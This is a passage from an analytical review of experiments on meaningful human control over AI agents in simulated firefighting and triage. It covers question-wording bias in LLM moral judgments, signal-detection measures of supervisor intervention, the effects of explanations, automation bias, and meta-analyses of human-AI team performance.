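A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. A model that approves of an action should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?" Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models ran in 23 configurations, many of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Over 1.35 million trials, every configuration showed at least one bias caused by the form of the question.

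When answering a yes-or-no question, a model may favour the word "yes" or "no", favour the option that appears first or last, or tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these tendencies by independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels, for example by replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 (where 1 is the strongest possible) towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option. It had almost no tendency to affirm or reject the proposal itself. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased in the usual test, which only reverses the question, but it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal. A model like this would lean towards sending a crew in when asked whether to send it, and towards keeping it out when asked whether to keep it out. With more reasoning, the pull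 fell to 0.22.

The yes-or-no format seems to have distorted judgments that were otherwise fairly stable. When the models stated their decisions in their own words, they committed to one option in 97.5% of responses. Two other models read these responses, and whenever both found a clear choice, they agreed on what it was. The decisions also correlated closely with the models' numerical ratings of the options (median correlation 0.87).

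The software around the model can therefore affect a team's moral decisions. A programmer might have the robot ask the model every minute whether to continue searching, or instead whether to stop, without realising that the wording matters. The resulting errors would all tend in the same direction and could recur throughout a mission. A supervisor who checked only a few decisions might find each defensible and miss the pattern.

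However, both studies tested models on isolated written dilemmas rather than in a team, with no supervisor to overrule them and no option of passing the decision on. The results therefore don't show how often a model would choose badly during a firefighting mission, or whether a person would catch the mistake. A supervisor might correct a biased choice, but a model that favours inaction might fail to call the supervisor. The results also don't apply to agents like the 2021 triage agent, which calculates the same score regardless of how the question is worded.

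In Huang's data, the wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided and made little difference when it clearly favoured one option. An allocation threshold would pass only some of these close decisions to a person, because a moral sensitivity score estimates how serious a decision is, not how evenly balanced it is. For example, the choice between evacuating a mildly injured victim first and putting out the fire first may be very close but still score low enough for the agent to keep it.

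## Whether people step in, and what explanations change

When the agent keeps a decision it should have passed to its human supervisor, the supervisor can still take it back, but this protects the team only if supervisors intervene. In 2024 Verhagen and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether supervisors intervene, and in 2025 they had 72 people supervise agents in simulated fires.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

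The method comes from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a morally sensitive decision that the agent has wrongly kept. The supervisor either takes the decision back or leaves it, so there are four possible results:

| | The decision is morally sensitive | The decision is not morally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor takes it back** | Hit | False alarm |
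| **Supervisor leaves it** | Miss (a missed intervention) | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise a supervisor's record. The hit rate is the share of decisions the agent wrongly kept that the supervisor takes back (hits / (hits + misses)). The true discovery rate is the share of overrides that were necessary (hits / (hits + false alarms)).

Suppose the agent keeps 100 decisions, of which 20 are morally sensitive, and two supervisors respond like this:

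| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 16 |
| Misses | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms | 4 | 24 |
| Correct rejections | 76 | 56 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% |
| True discovery rate | 67% | 40% |

Verhagen and colleagues discussed these rates with five experts on meaningful human control. Two of them argued that misses and the hit rate matter for control, while false alarms and the true discovery rate matter much less, because someone who steps in needlessly has still stayed aware and kept the responsibility. By this reasoning, supervisor B is clearly better, because B leaves only four sensitive decisions with the agent.

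That seems right for any single decision, since a false alarm only means that a person made a choice the agent could have made. It is less convincing over a whole mission, because false alarms can cause misses. Supervisor B steps in 40 times, and may overlook a grave decision while dealing with one of the 24 routine ones. The researchers kept both rates in their proposed evaluation method.

A higher hit rate can also mean two different things. A supervisor may be better at telling sensitive decisions from routine ones, or may simply be readier to step in. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell them apart with a quantity called d′:

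d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of routine decisions that the supervisor takes back, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Supervisor A has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and supervisor B has 80% and 30%. Both have a d′ of about 1.4, so B is no better than A at telling sensitive decisions from routine ones. B catches more sensitive decisions only because it takes back more decisions of both kinds. An explanation that moved a supervisor from A's rates to B's would reduce misses without improving the supervisor's ability to recognise sensitive decisions.

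To count hits and misses, researchers must also decide which decisions really are sensitive. In the 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues used the comfort limit of 4.2 from their survey. They counted overriding the agent on a decision below 4.2 as inefficient, and leaving it a decision at or above 4.2 as a missed intervention. They also counted giving the agent a decision scoring above 5.0 as an error. The four categories leave out this error because they cover only decisions the agent has kept.

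Under this standard, nobody could miss an intervention with the agent whose threshold was 3.5, because it never kept a decision scoring above 3.5. Every override of a decision it kept therefore counted as a false alarm. The experiment could test whether people catch sensitive decisions only with the other agent, whose threshold was 5.0, and only for scores between 4.2 and 5.0.

### The 2025 firefighting experiment

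Each participant supervised both agents, one in each of two burning buildings with 14 offices, for up to 15 minutes per building. The agents were called Brutus and Titus and differed only in their thresholds. Verhagen and colleagues varied the order of the buildings, the order of the agents and which agent had which name, and found that none of these changes significantly affected the results.

They also divided the participants into three groups, each of which saw one kind of explanation from both agents. They balanced the groups for gender, age, education and gaming experience, and for how willing people were to take risks, trust technology and accept utilitarian moral views. In every group, the agent's message described the situation and the options, and gave the predicted moral sensitivity and the allocation. The groups differed in what came on top of that:

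- One group received no additional information.
- One group saw feature contributions, a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score.
- One group saw potential consequences, the good and bad results that each option might have.

The researchers calculated the feature contributions with SHAP, a method that divides the difference between the average prediction and the actual score among the features. For a linear equation whose features vary independently, each contribution is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from its average value. If the average time to collapse were 30 minutes, for example, time would contribute −0.050 × 10 = −0.5 to the score of a rescue decision with 40 minutes left. Such a chart can show a supervisor why the score is 4.47 rather than 4.97, but not what might happen to the victim or the crew.

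No formula produced the potential consequences. The researchers wrote them by hand before the study, using what they knew about the tasks.

They also preregistered eight hypotheses, meaning that they published them in advance and could not adjust them to fit the data. Two concerned a composite score for human control, which was higher with the less autonomous agent but did not differ significantly between explanations. The other six concerned trust and agreement:

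| What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|
| People trust the less autonomous agent's abilities more | No significant difference |
| People trust the more autonomous agent's abilities less when it explains consequences | No significant difference |
| People trust the less autonomous agent more morally | Confirmed |
| Moral trust in the more autonomous agent is highest with no additional information, then with feature contributions, and lowest with consequences | No significant difference |
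| When both agents explain consequences, people agree less with the more autonomous one | Partly confirmed: people agreed less with it whatever it explained |
| People agree less with the more autonomous agent when it explains consequences than when it gives another explanation | Partly confirmed: people overrode both agents more, but did not report agreeing less |

### How often people stepped in

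The less autonomous agent passed 70.62% of decisions to the participants, and the more autonomous one passed 18.58%. Judging from the published statistics, each building involved about 13 decisions, so participants made roughly nine with the first agent and two or three with the second. When Verhagen and colleagues asked afterwards whether the agents had differed, only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78%) had noticed a difference.

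The participants had to think about fires and victims, and they answered the question at the end of a session that lasted about an hour. Even so, if a fire brigade raised its robot's threshold, many supervisors might not realise that the robot was now making most of the decisions.

With the more autonomous agent, participants took back an average of 26.99% of the decisions scoring between 4.2 and 5.0. The standard deviation was 29.70 percentage points, so some participants must have taken back more than half of these decisions and others fewer than one in six. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular supervisor will do.

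At the average rate, people would take back about 27 of every 100 sensitive decisions the agent kept. The researchers would count the other 73 or so as missed interventions.

How many of the 73 decisions left to the agent end badly depends on how often the agent chooses wrongly and on whether people take back the right decisions. Suppose the agent would get 10 of the 100 wrong. With the same 27% hit rate, all ten mistakes would remain if the 27 decisions people took back included none of those ten, about seven would remain if people chose the 27 at random, and none would remain if the 27 included all ten.

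Few missed interventions could have led to disaster in the experiment, because both agents followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible and the simulated firefighters turned back when sent into conditions that were too dangerous. Participants rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, with most participants rescuing everyone, and the share rescued did not differ significantly between the two agents. Researchers would need to test an agent that sometimes makes bad decisions to find out whether people catch them.

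### Trust, agreement and preference

Participants rated each agent from 0 to 7 on 16 words and phrases. Half measured capacity trust, with words such as "skilled" and "reliable", and half measured moral trust, with words such as "ethical" and "sincere". People could also answer that a word did not fit. Verhagen and colleagues report these averages:

| | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Difference |
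|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 5.92 | 5.65 | Not significant (p = 0.34) |
| Moral trust | 5.81 | 5.44 | Significant (p < 0.005) |

People trusted both agents a good deal. Moral trust differed significantly between the two, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The agents followed the same rules except for the threshold, so the difference presumably comes from how often each involved the participant. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on either form of trust. The researchers conclude that people based their trust mainly on what the agents did, and both agents competently rescued victims.

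In the survey, participants said that they agreed less with the more autonomous agent's allocations and felt less comfortable with them. The software also recorded people overriding this agent more often. That may be partly because it kept nearly three times as many decisions, which gave people more to take back. But that can't explain the lower agreement and comfort reported in the survey.

The paper's conclusion that people prefer more involvement also rests on a question about which agent they would choose in real life. The researchers report the answers only for the 38 people who had noticed a difference. Of these, 22 chose the less autonomous agent, 11 chose the more autonomous one and five had no preference. If the 33 people with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 8% of the time, so the answers are suggestive but fairly weak evidence.

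People agreed more with the agent that asked them more often, but when the other agent kept a sensitive decision for itself, they usually didn't step in. The two can be consistent, since answering a question is easier than noticing that the agent hasn't asked one, following the situation closely enough to have a view, and interrupting. The researchers recommend involving people more, and this evidence suggests that an agent that asks would do so more effectively than an override button.

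### What explaining the consequences changed

Participants who saw potential consequences overrode the agents more than the other two groups did. Verhagen and colleagues ranked all 144 results (72 people with two agents each) from least to most agreement. The average rank was 59 with potential consequences, 78 with feature contributions and 80 with no additional information. Feature contributions, the kind of explanation that engineers can generate automatically, therefore made almost no difference to whether people stepped in.

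The researchers then compared the explanations with what people did about each decision: leave the allocation alone, take the decision from the agent, or give it to the agent. The association was statistically significant but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086. Cramér's V runs from 0, for no association, to 1, for a perfect one. For this comparison the formula is

V = √(χ² / 2N)

where χ² is the test statistic, here 27.90, and N is the number of decisions. Solving for N gives about 1,890 decisions, which is where the figure of 13 per building comes from.

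A value this low means that the explanation someone had seen predicts very little about their response to a particular decision. It probably understates the effect on the decisions that matter here, though, because the agents had already passed almost half of the 1,890 decisions to the participants, who could not take back decisions they already had.

The p-value for this test, below 0.0001, overstates the strength of the evidence because the test treats the decisions as independent, although each participant made about 26 of them. A few people who intervened often could have raised their whole group's count. The comparison of ranks is more reliable on this point because it uses two results per person. In that comparison, the differences between the consequences group and the others were significant only at the 0.05 level.

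Showing people the consequences could help them pick out the sensitive decisions or just make them readier to step in, and the difference is important. The researchers plotted the share of decisions people took back from the more autonomous agent against the moral sensitivity score. Among people who saw consequences, the share rose once the score passed 4.1. The other two groups took back grave decisions about as often as minor ones, even though every message included the score.

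The plot supports the view that seeing consequences helped people discriminate between decisions. But people who saw consequences also took back more decisions in most of the lower ranges, and took somewhat more from the less autonomous agent, whose retained decisions all scored 3.5 or less. Some of the increase therefore looks like a general readiness to step in. The plot is also weak evidence, because each point represents 25 decisions on average and sometimes only 12, so a single override could move it by four to eight percentage points. The researchers presented the pattern as exploratory and did not test it separately. They did test whether the effect of explanations on overrides depended on the agent's autonomy, and found no significant interaction (p = 0.22).

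Interviews with 22 of the participants give some idea of why people took decisions back:

| Reason for taking a decision back | No additional information | Feature contributions | Potential consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | None reported |
| The agent's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Human control and responsibility | None reported | 4 | 5 |

Verhagen and colleagues think that explaining consequences reminds people that they are responsible for what happens next, citing how often people mentioned control and responsibility. But people who saw feature contributions gave this reason four times, compared with five for people who saw explanations of consequences, and as a group they hardly overrode more than people with no additional information. If a reminder of responsibility were enough to make people step in, feature contributions should have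 increased overrides too.

They also suggest that people with no additional information may not have understood enough to intervene with confidence. However, the participant they quote for this, who had not understood how the agent calculated sensitivity, gave that as a reason to rely less on the score, judge each case personally and take decisions back.

Perhaps describing the consequences increased overrides for simpler reasons, without any deeper sense of responsibility. Someone who has just read that a victim may die or that firefighters may be hurt has the main considerations in front of them and can choose quickly. They may also take the text as a hint that they ought to act.

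The hand-written texts also limit what a designer can conclude, because their writers knew how the simulated fire behaved, for example that extinguishing it first could leave the exit blocked. An agent in a real building would have to predict such things itself. If it failed to predict the blocked exit, its supervisor would receive a clear and persuasive explanation that left out the most important consequence.

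Describing consequences can steer people towards one option even when the description is accurate, which Verhagen and colleagues (2024) wanted to rule out. Their experiment does not show whether this happened, because they report how often people took decisions back from the agent, but not which option people then chose or whether they chose better than the agent would have.

### Agreement or inattention

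Verhagen and colleagues interpret the 26.99% as a sign that participants "struggled to act upon their assumed responsibility". That may be true, but leaving a decision with the agent doesn't show a person's reason for doing so. In the experiment's measure of agreement, leaving a decision alone counts as agreeing with the agent, but in its measure of how well people interacted with the agent, the same behaviour counts as a missed intervention when the decision scores 4.5.

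There is a fairly good case that people didn't intervene because they agreed with the agents. Interviewees who hadn't intervened mostly said they trusted the agents and found them competent, predictable and ethical. They were right about the competence, since the agents followed the guidelines and rescued nearly everyone. A supervisor who checks a decision, finds it sound and leaves it alone has done the job properly. The scheme still counts this as a miss, because it records who decided and not how carefully the supervisor checked.

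People may also have disagreed about which decisions were sensitive. The limit of 4.2 summarises the answers of all the survey raters, many of whom must have had a higher or lower limit. A participant comfortable with an agent deciding anything up to 4.8 has no reason to take back a decision scoring 4.5. The researchers expect that changing the limit would hardly affect their results, because they used it only to calculate how often people intervened correctly. This is true of the findings on trust and agreement, but the 26.99% figure depends directly on the limit.

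The evidence for inattention is more indirect. Almost half of the participants did not notice that one agent was making far more decisions than the other. In the groups that saw no consequences, people were no more likely to take back a decision when its score was high. If they had weighed each decision the agent kept and agreed with most of them, they should still have objected more often to the grave ones, unless their view of which decisions were grave differed from the agent's scoring.

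Supervisors probably often overlooked decisions the agent kept for itself and often noticed them and agreed, but the experiment can't establish the proportions. To find out, researchers could pause the task after such a decision and ask whether the supervisor had noticed it, how sensitive they thought it was and whether they had wanted to make it themselves. This would be a small addition, since Verhagen and colleagues already paused each task twice to ask what participants knew about the situation and the agent. The answer would also affect the remedy, because making the agent's messages more prominent could help a brigade whose supervisors overlook decisions but would achieve nothing if they had read the messages and agreed.

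It is also unclear how far the results apply to real supervisors. The researchers recruited 72 participants from their university and personal contacts, of whom 68 were aged 18 to 34 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. An experienced fire officer might step in more often, knowing how quickly a building can become deadly, or less often, recognising that the agent was following the guidelines. The experiment also put no lives at stake. The researchers reply that testing people face to face kept them engaged, which online studies often fail to do, and that the time pressure resembled that of other urgent work. They also call for tests in real applications.

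### Other studies of explanations

Fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explanations on people, according to a 2025 paper by Ashley Suh and others that Verhagen and colleagues cite. The two studies most comparable to the firefighting experiment come from the same university.

Ibanez (2024) ran a similar simulated fire with 40 students for *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Verhagen and Tielman. The agent's threshold was 4.1. Half of the explanations stayed the same throughout and included a full chart of feature contributions. The others became shorter as a type of decision recurred, and their chart lost detail in four stages, on the theory that an experienced supervisor needs less explanation.

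Shrinking the explanations made no significant difference to anything Ibanez measured. Capacity trust was 5.38 with constant explanations and 5.53 with shrinking ones, and satisfaction was 3.89 and 3.82 out of 5, respectively. People overrode 6% of allocations with constant explanations and 2.85% with shrinking ones (p = 0.25).

People rarely overrode the agent because, with a threshold of 4.1, it kept almost no decisions that would count as sensitive under the 2025 standard. They overrode it about half as often with the shrinking explanations, which would be a serious drawback if the difference were real, but 40 people are too few to tell. Assuming two groups of 20, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is −2 to +8 percentage points. The study therefore does not prove that supervisors can safely do with less information.

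Ibanez suggests that the constant explanations were already so detailed that there was little to improve, and that the robot's reliable behaviour may have affected trust more than its explanations did. The 2025 experiment fits the second suggestion. It also tested a simpler message without feature contributions, which Ibanez had proposed as a comparison. People trusted and overrode the agent about as much with this message as with the full chart.

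In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) moved from simulations to a physical robot that proposes three places to search, explains its suggestions and drives to the one the operator picks. He compared it with a robot that the operator steers by joystick. After 26 people without firefighting experience watched videos of both, their ratings of how much they would trust each robot did not differ significantly (5.54 for the explaining robot and 5.82 for the joystick robot). They expected the explaining robot to be less usable and more work for its operator, and they preferred the joystick robot.

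Four other people tried both robots themselves and were more positive. They found the joystick frustrating and liked the suggested destinations. A firefighting expert who watched the videos also saw value in the suggestions. But two of the four said they had not really used the chart of the features behind the robot's best and worst suggestions. This resembles the 2025 result, in which a chart of feature contributions barely changed people's behaviour.

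The comparison can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the robot that gave them also drove itself. Ratings from people who only watched videos are also doubtful evidence about teamwork, as Verhagen concludes after finding that they contradicted ratings from people who had operated the robots. The study doesn't support the idea that adding explanations makes people trust a robot more. More trust isn't always desirable, since a supervisor who trusts an unreliable agent has less reason to check it.

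A better aim is trust that matches the agent's reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust. Verhagen reports first evidence, from an earlier simulation in the same dissertation, that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an agent. Supervisors in dynamic allocation mostly watch the agent and read its messages, so they get little experience of acting jointly with it during a mission. They could gain that experience in training, by doing searches and rescues with the agent before they have to judge which of its decisions to take back.

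## Workload, time pressure and the handover to the human

Even a willing supervisor needs to understand the situation before taking over a decision. When the firefighting robot hands over a rescue decision, its supervisor may have been watching another part of the building. The handover has to convey the state of the task (where the victim is, how hot it is, whether a big fire is already out), the options still open, and the moral context, meaning whom each option puts at risk. It should probably also give the time left and what the robot will do if nobody answers. A supervisor who doesn't know the state of the task may send a crew in while every big fire is still burning, and one who misses the moral context may treat the message as a routine question.

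Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) propose different kinds of explanation for the decisions an agent passes to a human and those it makes itself. When it passes on a decision, the agent should explain how the case differs from an ordinary one, for instance that two patients need intensive care and only one bed is left. When it intends to make the decision itself, there is often no obvious alternative to contrast, so it should list the features that led to its choice.

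Van der Waa and colleagues cite a NATO research group that defines control as the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to affect the outcome. In a fire these requirements conflict, because every extra line of explanation that informs the supervisor also takes time to read. A simulated minute in the firefighting experiment lasts six seconds. If the clock kept running while a supervisor spent half a minute on a handover, five simulated minutes would pass. The supervisor would then decide on a rescue handed over 40 minutes before collapse with 35 minutes left, using a description of the fire that was already out of date.

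The delay also grows faster than the workload. Suppose messages reach a supervisor at random, and most decisions are quick but a few take much longer. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from message to answer is

t = s / (1 − s/a)

where s is the average time the supervisor spends on a decision and a is the average gap between messages. Some illustrative values:

| Average gap between messages | Average time spent on a decision | Average time until the answer |
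|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 40 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |

In the third row, reading each message for ten more seconds adds three minutes to the average wait. A busy supervisor who skips the explanations may therefore be acting reasonably.

### Too much work and too little

Hurried people also miss more of a machine's errors. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure hurt performance with and without a decision aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had people accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants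 caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

Salatino and colleagues then tested moral decisions by having 36 military cadets and officers play drone operators who chose whether to attack, sometimes with civilians at risk and sometimes with advice from an AI system. After each choice, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. The average fell from 75.2 without AI advice to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with a 15-second limit to 70.8 with a four-second limit. These drops are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers had also expected time pressure to make people rely on the advice and decide differently, but the only significant effect they report on the choices came from the type of scenario. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether hurried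 people choose worse.

Having too little to do also causes problems. Salatino and colleagues cite research linking very reliable automation to overreliance, which may leave people less able to decide well when the system fails. A supervisor who has seen an agent handle 50 routine decisions correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully.

One remedy is to let the allocation depend on workload. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents could estimate a person's state from physiological measurements or from a failure to respond, and adjust how they collaborate. A robot could then pass on more decisions when its supervisor is idle and fewer when the supervisor is busy. This fits the cost rule for handing over decisions, since a busy person has less attention to spare. However, an overloaded supervisor also cannot check the extra decisions the robot would keep.

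### Seven health professionals and a triage agent

The triage study by van der Waa and colleagues shows how this feels to people who know the work. Four of the seven participants had experience of triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each first triaged 16 simulated patients alone, then a new set of 16 with each of three agents, always in the same order:

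- The first agent gave statistics and advice, and the professional made every decision.
- The second allocated decisions dynamically. It kept some patients and passed others to the professional, who could change the allocation.
- The third made every decision itself, using values the professional had stated beforehand, while the professional watched.

Six participants completed the dynamic allocation round, and technical problems kept one other from trying it. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards, using short questionnaires as a starting point. Participants rated the realism of both the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100.

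Dynamic allocation made the work faster and helped people concentrate on their own patients. But five people agreed that it was hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients too, because each intensive care bed it filled left one fewer for their own.

Two people left patients with the agent without reading its explanations, because reading took too long. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner. This was arguably a sound moral choice, since untreated patients got worse while they waited, but it would look the same as inattention in a log of overrides. Everyone valued being able to override the agent and said it added to their sense of control.

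Agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 out of 5 with the advising agent and 4.16 with dynamic allocation. With so few people, this is a very small change. Four of the seven gave the top rating with the advising agent and three gave the next one down, so two or three people lowering their rating by one point would account for the whole drop, depending on who missed the second round. The interviews are better evidence, and in them the professionals tended to feel responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's.

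The third agent, which decided everything, made all the participants uncomfortable, mainly because they could not overrule it. One did not feel part of a team, and four said that stress and the pace left them with little motivation to supervise. Another said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. Some recognised their values in the agent's choices, but nobody felt that stating those values beforehand had given them control.

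The most worrying result involved the advising agent. Many participants changed their decision when its advice differed from their own opinion, and one explained that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten non-experts, whom the researchers had asked to assign care as if there were no shortage of beds.

The study can suggest problems but cannot show how common they are. Every participant met the agents in the same order, so practice and tiredness may explain some of the differences between rounds. The researchers wrote their own questionnaires and used them mainly to prompt discussion. Some counts for dynamic allocation add up to seven people, although only six completed it. The researchers did not count missed interventions, so the link between losing the overview and missing a grave decision is plausible but untested here.

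### When the person divides the patients

Van den Bosch and colleagues put their 21 lay participants through a similar sequence. Everyone again began alone, but then worked with the three agents in random order, which was an important improvement. In the 2021 version of the middle design, the agent did the first sorting. Here the human did it, assigning some patients to the agent, which could still refer close cases back.

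| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How much people liked the task | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| How believable they found it | Lowest with the autonomous agent |
| Moral load, the strain of making moral choices | Lower with the autonomous agent than in any other round |
| Self-rated control | No significant difference |
| Contentment with the decisions | No significant difference |
| Compliance with triage guidelines | Highest when person and agent divided the patients, then with advice |
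| Surviving patients | Most with advice or divided patients |

According to the paper's abstract, people "were able to exercise more control" when an agent advised them or shared the patients with them. Participants' own ratings don't support this, since the differences between rounds could have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.10). The claim is more defensible if control means getting the team to follow the guidelines, which is another way the researchers measured it.

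Only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, but intensive care beds were too scarce for anyone to comply every time. The improvement over working alone may partly reflect practice, because the solo round always came first. The comparison between the three agents is more trustworthy because their order was random, and the divided teams complied significantly more often than the other two. The published statistics suggest that advised teams nevertheless kept more patients alive. The researchers do not claim that their model of patients' health is medically valid, so this is weak evidence about real patients, but it suggests that following guidelines more often does not necessarily save more lives.

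The moral load score is also ambiguous, because one of the four statements used to measure it was about feeling responsible for the patients. A low score may mean that the agent spared participants a painful choice, or that they had stopped feeling responsible for the patients. Several participants told the experiment leader that they felt less involved when the agent decided everything, which favours the second reading.

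Unlike the professionals, these participants reported a fairly good overview and little time pressure. They reported this across the study, not only for the design in which they chose which patients to hand over, though that choice may have made the work easier to follow. People without medical training may also not have known what they were overlooking. Many told the experiment leader that they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing.

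### Automation bias

Van der Waa and colleagues suspected automation bias in their participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Overlooking problems is the greater danger in dynamic allocation, because an agent that keeps a grave decision has in effect classified it as routine, and a supervisor who accepts that classification sees no reason to intervene.

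Most of the medical evidence concerns wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
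|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The system was simulated and no patient depended on the answers, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic.

People seem to defer more readily when they have less at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs, which include all four that found no bias. The radiologists are an exception. Still, the survey gives some reason to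 think that 72 mostly young volunteers in a simulated fire would defer more readily than a fire officer responsible for a real crew.

People who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with deliberate, serious errors. About 70% of them consulted it, and the group assigned the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that trained physicians remained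 vulnerable, but it can't show whether the training helped, since all of them had received it.

Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers from a model held back or worsened physicians' diagnoses, and that showing them its reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are very imprecise. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to check. This is a particular concern for moral sensitivity scores. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a supervisor who doubts a score of 3.4 can check it only against their own judgement, which takes time to form.

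### When people and AI do better together

Whether a human check improves decisions on average is a separate question. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined experiments on people working with generative AI. Their results closely match those of their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older systems. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

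| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A g of +0.53 means, roughly, that the average human-AI combination does better than 70% of people working alone. But the combination usually does worse than the better of the two working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. If people saw the AI's answers before giving their own, they replaced correct AI answers with wrong ones in four more cases per 100 than they corrected wrong ones.

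How well a human-AI combination performs depends heavily on which of the two is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, combinations beat the better party by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations also did worse than the better party on decision tasks and better on content creation, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

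Trials with physicians fit the general pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that a language model improved physicians' performance on treatment decisions, but physicians using the model still did no better than the model alone.

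This means that a supervisor who overrides the agent more often won't necessarily improve the team's decisions. If the agent follows the guidelines well and the supervisor is tired, overrides may on average make outcomes slightly worse. People who believe that a human must make the grave decisions may accept that loss. They can't estimate its size from the meta-analyses, because the experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, and there is no agreed way to score most moral decisions.

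Vaccaro and colleagues did find support for dividing the work. When people and AI handled different parts of a task, the results were better than those of people alone and those of whichever party performed better alone. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. This is compatible with a model's reasoning having failed to protect the physicians, since an explanation can help on average, when the AI is mostly right, and still fail when it is wrong.

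The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each step. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and call the findings about division of labour and explanations exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways, such as having tasks that are easy to split.

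The 2025 triage experiment supports the same conclusion, since the teams that divided the patients followed the guidelines most often. But in that experiment a person chose which patients to hand to the agent, and could keep any that looked troubling. An agent that does the sorting has to recognise the troubling cases itself, and the professionals in the 2021 study who tried to check the agent's sorting found that they had to keep watching every patient.

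## Responsibility, and how human control is measured

Suppose the more autonomous firefighting agent makes a rescue decision itself while its supervisor is busy with another message. It wrongly sends a crew into excessive heat while every big fire is still burning, and a firefighter suffers severe burns. The supervisor could have taken the decision back. The officer who approved the threshold let the agent make decisions this serious, and the brigade decided how many messages one supervisor had to handle. All three contributed to the injury, but none chose to send the crew in.

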